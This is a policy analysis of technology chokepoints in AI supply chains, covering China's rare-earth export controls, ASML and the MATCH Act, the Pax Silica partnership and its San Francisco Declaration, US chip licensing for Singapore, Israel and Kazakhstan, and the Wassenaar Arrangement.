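China has repeatedly used its own chokepoint against the United States. In April 2025, after new US tariffs, it began to require licences for exports of seven of the 17 rare earth elements and of magnets made with them. *How to Break China's Minerals Chokehold* (Freymann, 2025) describes buyers in North America, Europe and East Asia scrambling for supplies within weeks. In July the US government lifted a recent ban on selling chip-design software to China, as part of a deal meant to restore the supply. Commerce Secretary Lutnick also linked the agreement on magnets to that month's decision to allow H20 chip sales to China.

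On 9 October 2025 China went much further. Foreign companies would need its permission to export goods they had made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 percent of the value. This was China's version of the foreign direct product rule. President Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff and a ban on critical software, as Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* recounts. Three weeks later he and Xi Jinping met in Busan and both sides retreated:

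| China | United States |
|---|---|
| suspended the October controls for a year | postponed its rule on companies at least half owned by listed firms |
| suspended its ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | cut its average tariff on Chinese goods from 57 to 47 percent |
| kept the April licences | kept most chip controls |

China gave up less than it appears from the two lists, because it had announced the October controls only weeks earlier and the older licensing system stayed in place. The US government had to postpone an export control it had presented as a security measure. But China did not obtain the newest American chips, so its leverage had limits too.

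The truce is still temporary. On 9 November 2026 China extended the suspension of the October controls to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. Its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban now runs to 27 January, but a ban on supplying US military users remains in force (Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026)). These short extensions let China renew the threat during the trade talks.

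Fishman attributes China's success to the difference between what China and the United States stood to lose. China earned about $3.4 billion from exports of rare earths and magnets in 2024. US government researchers, using a model, estimated that losing 30 percent of the neodymium supply would reduce American output by 2.2 percent, or more than $600 billion. China's control lists did not include neodymium itself, but they did include other elements found in many neodymium magnets. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, the American loss would be far larger than China's export earnings.

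China also meets Dylan's other conditions. It doesn't rely on American troops, and it had restricted minerals before, so p was high.

Buyers have found few substitutes so far. Some antimony reached the United States through Thailand and Mexico despite the ban. No new source of gallium was likely to produce at large scale within a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* in November 2025. A rare earth mine typically takes nine years to open, though US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the United States could break China's hold within two years. Japan's experience supports a slower estimate, since it needed more than a decade after China held back shipments in 2010 to reduce its dependence on China from about 90 percent to about 60 percent. Akimitsu's comparison of reserves with refining is more encouraging in the long run, because the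 minerals are much less concentrated in the ground than in the refineries, and governments can pay for refineries.

### Dependence as a restraint

There is a good reply to the sceptics that doesn't require anyone to make a threat. Farrell and Newman cite the political scientist Joseph Nye, who argued that "entanglement" makes states less willing to launch attacks that would also damage themselves. Suppose a government would gain G by acting against a supplier's country, lose L through damage to its own supply, and face retaliation R with probability p. It acts only if

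G > L + p × R

If a larger power would lose enough by going without an input, that will restrain it even when there is no chance that the supplier will withhold the input. In April 2025 the US government exempted chips and chipmaking machines from most of its new tariffs because American companies needed them, although no ally had threatened to withhold them. Taiwanese hopes for a "silicon shield" rest on the same logic, since the United States has more reason to defend an island that makes its chips.

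This reply also changes how Dylan's interviews can be interpreted. US officials who wanted to keep the alliance healthy and to keep American parts in allied machines were considering what the United States could lose. The Dutch position may have influenced them even if they never feared an embargo.

But this kind of restraint does more to keep the input flowing than to protect its supplier. The MATCH Act would take away much of ASML's Chinese business while leaving its American customers with all the machines they need. A dependent country can also reduce L by producing more of the input itself. The Trump administration wants American factories to meet 40 percent of domestic demand for advanced chips by the end of its term. Taiwan's government calls that impossible, and only one of TSMC's six planned factories in Arizona was operating by early 2026. If the United States comes close to the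 target, Taiwan's chip industry will give it less protection.

### Does using a chokepoint destroy it?

Every restriction gives the target a reason to find another supplier. The broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had built a prototype EUV machine, though ORF Middle East's *ASML bottleneck* notes that it is not yet commercially viable.

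A country that loses access to a critical machine can't replace it quickly if the machine is hard to build. China had imported 343 DUV machines from ASML by early 2026, while its own industry could make about five a year, according to VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”*. Chinese memory makers have also stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales would take time to have an effect. Stopping maintenance would work faster, with output deteriorating within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+. It might also encourage Chinese engineers to take the machines apart and copy them.

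John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, thinks restraint would not save ASML's position either. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that he told a Dutch newspaper China will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push the company out of the market. China would probably seek independence anyway, as it has with AI chips, but in the meantime its purchases help pay for the research that keeps ASML ahead.

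Fishman points out that when to use leverage depends on the goal. A government should let the other side become dependent and hold its leverage in reserve if it wants to deter a future attack, but should cut the other side off now if it wants to weaken a rival. The Netherlands has used its leverage to weaken China, largely at the request of the United States, and will have less left if it ever needs to deter China on its own behalf.

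### Choosing where to build leverage

The Tony Blair Institute, a London policy organisation, offers governments a method for deciding which dependencies deserve attention. Sim, Smith and Kakkad (2026), in *Technological Chokepoints*, score a technology on three measures:

- exposure, meaning how concentrated the supply is and how hard it would be to switch;
- strategic importance for security, the economy and later innovation;
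- feasibility, meaning whether the government can do anything useful about it.

The scores rest on expert judgement and lead to different policies. Britain depends heavily on Amazon and Microsoft for cloud services but accounts for only about 3 percent of world demand, so Sim and colleagues advise it to manage the dependence and not build a rival. This advice suits Larry Ellison, co-founder of the American cloud company Oracle, whose foundation is the institute's largest donor, but Britain's small share of demand is a sound reason for it.

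To assess its leverage, a government reverses the first measure and asks how exposed other countries are to something it controls. ASML scores very highly on this measure. Sim and colleagues nevertheless recommend keeping such a position as a deterrent within an alliance, because a country that used it to pressure customers could ruin its own company and discourage investors from founding the next one there.

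They see a better opening in quantum computing, where no design has won and no supplier dominates. Finland makes specialised cooling equipment and Germany makes lasers, and EU governments could place large orders now to keep such companies in Europe. This would be cheaper than trying to recreate ASML, but governments would risk buying parts that the winning design may not need. The orders would also address only Dylan's first condition. A Finnish cooling company that used American components and sold mostly to American customers would leave its government in much the same position as the Dutch one.

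## Trusted-partner groups and what membership brings

Few countries control a chokepoint strong enough to deter others from cutting off their supply, so many try to secure it by becoming recognised partners of the United States. The main group for this in AI is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025.

### Who belongs to Pax Silica

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025: the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* also counts the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates among the founders, but KBS World's *Pax Silica* reports that both attended the summit without signing. According to the Hudson Institute (2026), Qatar and the United Arab Emirates became the eighth and ninth signatories. Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration,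 we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026) reports that India joined in February 2026.

The group grew most at its second summit, on 25 June 2026. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) counts nine new parties that day, while Digital Policy Alert counts ten. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists 21 members after the summit, including Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU. The European Commission signed for the EU, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The National's list also includes five EU countries separately, so the number of members depends partly on how one counts the EU.

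The latest dated count of Pax Silica signatories is 25 in August 2026, from *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, a timeline by the Washington technology think tank ITIF. The figure of 35 countries that often appears in press reports is the number that signed the AI Opportunity Statement, a separate text about spreading the use of AI from the June summit.

### What the members promised

On access to technology, the *Pax Silica Declaration* says only that its signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners". It does not define a trusted partner or say who decides which countries qualify. On export control, the signatories recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies", so each government keeps its own rules. The declaration creates no secretariat, list of controlled goods or procedure for disputes. A Reuters report carried by The Indian Express,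 *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, calls the framework non-binding.

The benefits so far are mostly commercial. Reuters mentions access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects, and the State Department announced a consortium of investors in March. The National reports that in June the department announced Pax Pass, a scheme to speed up members' shipments through Panama with pre-approved processing and cargo checks. AI accelerators usually travel by air, so Pax Pass will probably help exporters of heavier goods more than buyers of chips.

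### The San Francisco Declaration

Ten members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November 2026. They were the seven founders plus Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India. The declaration, which Tulsa Today reproduced, mainly defines what the signatories want to protect.

Sensitive technologies are the goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains, and the means of producing them. An item qualifies if hostile actors could use it to gain a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the signatories. It also qualifies if its unauthorised transfer or misuse could seriously threaten the signatories' economic or national security.

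Critical infrastructure means the physical and digital systems that AI supply chains depend on, where disruption, hostile control or a data leak would cause significant harm. Most of the examples concern transport, such as ports, terminals and logistics platforms. Data centres are not named, but the general wording would cover them.

These definitions are much broader than a control list. An engineer can calculate whether a chip reaches the US threshold of 4,800 TPP, but each government has to judge for itself what counts as a "hostile actor" or a "significant risk". Japan and Singapore could both accept the definition and still disagree about whether a data centre may rent H100s to Tencent. The signatories did not fully agree on terminology either. According to a footnote, some of them use "super intelligence" to refer to artificial intelligence.

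They also resolved to set up working groups and proposed five, which would cover policies that favour innovation, the use of AI in key sectors, cooperation along the supply chain, "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs", and AI security and resilience. The group on safe harbours could matter most to chip buyers. In law, a safe harbour usually protects a company from penalties if it meets certain conditions, so a data centre with approved customer checks might get easier treatment. The signatories have not said whether they mean something similar.

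Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to a Financial Times report cited in Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). It is unclear whether they did.

### Singapore and Israel after the signing

BIS released its rule on remote access on 16 November, the day after the ceremony, and the rule took effect on 19 November. It singles out five countries for a higher risk of diversion, and Singapore is the only San Francisco signatory among them.

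Singtel, Singapore's largest telecoms company, is about half owned by Temasek, the state investment company. Its AI cloud serves only Singapore, and most of the customers are public bodies or research agencies, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*. Singtel has installed 4 of the 6 megawatts it plans, and the remaining 2 would be enough to run and cool about 1,500 H100s. It will need US permission for chips of that class, though it expects little disruption. An American-owned company in the same building could use the exemption for US firms.

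Other buyers have had more trouble. *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*, a 4 December opinion article in The Business Times, reports that shipments are stalling while companies work out what the rule requires. Nvidia and other suppliers have reportedly paused or reduced deliveries, though Singapore's government calls those reports unconfirmed. Singaporean buyers that resell the chips, even to another local company, also need a licence.

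Israel's difficulty is that, as Holland & Knight note, its chip designers cannot qualify as authorised under the November rule. Taiwanese designers can, although Taiwan had only guest status when Pax Silica began. Israeli officials still welcomed the declaration. Erez Askal, head of the National AI Directorate, is quoted in Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* as saying that sovereignty in AI comes from "Collaborative Sovereignty and deep alliances".

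Signing Pax Silica has had no visible effect on whether a country needs a licence to receive advanced chips. Six of the nine partners that signed in San Francisco can normally receive them without one: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. All six could do so before Pax Silica existed. Qatar has needed a licence since 2023, Singapore needs one now, and the Emirates need one except for companies with prior approval. Canada needs no licence, although it was not on The National's list of members in June.

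### Why a trusted partner can still need a licence

US officials treat partnership and diversion risk as separate questions. A government can be a reliable partner while companies on its territory send chips to China. In *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern*, Chen notes that Nvidia booked $10.2 billion of sales in Singapore in the quarter to July 2025, 81 percent more than a year earlier. Chen also cites press reports that companies linked to a former Megaspeed executive had re-exported at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China. The allegation is unproven, but even a much smaller diversion would justify some concern about Singapore, regardless of any agreements its government had signed.

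Helberg defended the policy on 1 December. "Knowing where a chip is installed answers only half the question," he said, because officials also need to know who can use it from abroad. In The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*, he promised that "trustworthy entities will continue to get access to American technology" and praised Singapore's cooperation with US investigators.

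By "entities" Helberg presumably means companies, and a licensing system lets officials examine them one at a time. But the November rule starts with the country rather than the company's conduct, and then exempts recipients with an American parent. Singtel has to apply because it is Singaporean, although officials may well approve it quickly. When US officials call Singapore a trusted partner, they are describing its government's policy, and the label gives Singaporean companies no right to buy chips.

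Membership might still help a company get its licence, because officials will consider how closely its country cooperates with US enforcement. But Singapore was already cooperating on Megaspeed before Pax Silica existed.

The new rule quickly led to talks. On 17 November Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, spoke with Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export control. The two governments then agreed to work on practical arrangements for "continued trusted access", according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*. They have not announced what those arrangements are.

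Responsibility is also divided within the US government. The State Department runs Pax Silica, but the Commerce Department issues licences, and the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the November rule. So the diplomats who recruit partners cannot promise them chips. Chen sees the rule as displeasure over a real security problem, rather than an attempt to extract money from Singapore or help American businesses there. Yet the US government had known about remote access for years, and Megaspeed openly advertised it. A partnership based on consultation could have dealt with the problem earlier.

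### Kazakhstan and the rival organisation

China launched its own group in July 2026. Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China* reports that representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. WAICO is more formal than Pax Silica because it is an intergovernmental organisation with a permanent seat. Its stated aims are international cooperation and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI. President Xi Jinping has used it to promote China's open-weight models.

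Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. It signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June and became a founding member of WAICO the next month. It has good reasons to belong to both, since it shares a long border with China and has minerals the United States wants to buy. Its government hoped Pax Silica would bring investment, technology transfer and AI infrastructure.

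In August, Reuters reported on an undated draft letter from the State Department to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The draft says that signing the Pax Silica declaration is a commitment incompatible with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It does not mention China, but a US official told Reuters that countries would lose their place in the US-led coalition if they also joined China's. Reuters could not establish when the State Department would send the letter, or whether officials would change it first.

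The demand has little basis in what the members signed. The declaration contains no exclusivity clause and no procedure for expelling members. At least ten of the letter's recipients had signed only the opportunity statement, so they had not made the commitment the letter describes. When Pax Silica began, the State Department called it "a positive-sum partnership" and denied that it was about isolating others, according to Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies* (2025).

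The letter still has a reasonable argument behind it, because a member that also sits in a Chinese-led organisation might pass on what other members share about weak points in their supply chains. But that risk depends on what Kazakhstan does with the information, and a government can share secrets with China without joining WAICO. The draft, as reported, objects to membership but not to the use of Chinese technology, so Kazakhstan may have to leave WAICO while Singapore's national AI programme can apparently keep building on Alibaba's Qwen.

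Kazakhstan also has less to lose from being excluded from Pax Silica than the threat suggests. It has needed a US licence for advanced chips since 2023, and joining the group did not change that. If excluded, it would lose some investment and perhaps some goodwill when US officials consider licences for chip exports to Kazakhstan.

### Other ways to cooperate

Governments had worked together on sensitive technology long before Pax Silica, and some of those arrangements do affect who gets chips.

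| Arrangement | Who sets the list | Who enforces it | What a member gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | no common list | each government, under its own law | joint investment, a place in working groups |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 42 states, by consensus | each government | a shared list, news of refused sales, better status under some US rules |
| Dutch and Japanese controls | each government, after talks with the US | its own licensing office | exemption from some US rules |
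| US deals with Gulf states | the US government | the US Commerce Department, with help from the host | chips |
| European projects of December 2026 | no list | the companies, through contracts | capital and customers |

### Wassenaar's veto

The Wassenaar Arrangement has coordinated export controls on weapons and dual-use goods since 1996. Its 42 members include the United States, Japan, South Korea, India, Russia and most of Europe, but not China, Israel or Singapore. Members agree on a common control list, which each government writes into its own law, and tell one another about some of the sales they refuse. This makes it harder for a buyer refused in one country to buy from another.

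Every change to the Wassenaar list needs consensus, so a single member can block it. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western officials have complained that Russia uses this veto to hold up new controls. The list covers some powerful computers but does not include 3A090, the US category for AI chips. Singapore bases its own list on Wassenaar and similar groups, so the US threshold does not automatically become Singaporean law. In The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls but acts against companies that use its territory to evade them. Its own inquiry into Megaspeed ended with a warning to one former executive and a ban on her re-entry.

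Wassenaar membership still matters under US rules, which let chip designers from two country groups qualify as authorised. Group A:1 consists of Wassenaar members, with a few exceptions, and group A:5 consists of countries that get the most favourable US treatment. BIS moved the Emirates into A:5 in July 2026, so an Emirati designer can apparently qualify while an Israeli one cannot, even though Israel has a far larger chip design industry.

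### Matching national controls

When consensus fails, a few governments can adopt similar controls separately. After talks with the United States, Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and Dutch controls on advanced lithography machines took effect that September. Neither government named China in its rules. Each wrote its own list and issues its own licences, so coverage and timing can differ. These differences allowed ASML to make large shipments to China that autumn.

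In return, these two countries received an exemption from the extended foreign direct product rule in December 2024. Pax Silica has not given Singapore this exemption. Three months earlier, the US government had created a licence exception for certain quantum computers, chipmaking tools and other items going to countries with equivalent controls. A government could read both texts and see what it had to do to qualify.

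Singapore could try the same approach by adding the US chip threshold to its own law and refusing re-exports to China. That would address diversion more directly than another declaration, though the US government would not have to remove the licence requirement in return. The exemptions are not permanent either, since the MATCH Act could put Dutch and Japanese companies under direct US controls again. France opposes the act too, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026).

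### Chips by bilateral deal

The Gulf states have obtained more chips by negotiating bilaterally with the US government. In November 2025, a month before Pax Silica began, the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions. Seven months later, Saudi Arabia was not on The National's list of Pax Silica members.

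The licence-free treatment that the Emirates received in July 2026 also came from a bilateral agreement, signed in May 2025. BIS justified the new status by citing the promises on diversion and investment, the Emirates' defence partnership with the United States, and their support for a US military operation. The two military reasons do not bear on diversion, the risk that the US government gives for requiring a licence for Singapore, because chips can still be diverted from a country that is a valuable military partner.

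A bilateral deal can specify quantities, companies and security conditions, which makes it easier to check than a general promise. But the US government alone decides whether the partner has kept its side. Most countries also cannot get such a deal, because few can offer tens of billions of dollars, cheap energy and military bases.

### Cooperation without the United States

In the newest attempt to cooperate without the United States, French President Emmanuel Macron and Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced joint AI projects by eight companies on 3 December 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) lists the companies as Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. ASML and Mistral will develop computing capacity in Europe, and several of the others plan large chip design centres. Another 80 companies presented about 30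 projects worth more than €3 billion in total.

The French presidency expects the eight companies' projects to add as much as €150 billion a year to Europe's economy in the first half of the 2030s. That is a little under 1 percent of the EU's output, which is very optimistic for plans at this stage. The ownership ties are stronger evidence of commitment. IO+ reports that ASML has invested €1.7 billion in Mistral and holds about 11 percent of it, so the company with Europe's strongest chokepoint has a direct interest in a European AI developer.

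At the same conference, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said Europe had seen "the United States and China restrict access to advanced technologies" over the past year. The Commission had signed the Pax Silica declaration five months earlier. Von der Leyen concluded that Europe should invest where its dependence is most dangerous. The Commission is preparing a fund that could take stakes in AI and chip companies.

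The European partners have no control list to enforce and do not ask one another to leave other groups. A member gains investors, customers and perhaps a second source for some services. But none of the eight companies makes AI accelerators, so the computing capacity that ASML and Mistral plan will probably rely on American chips, at least at first.
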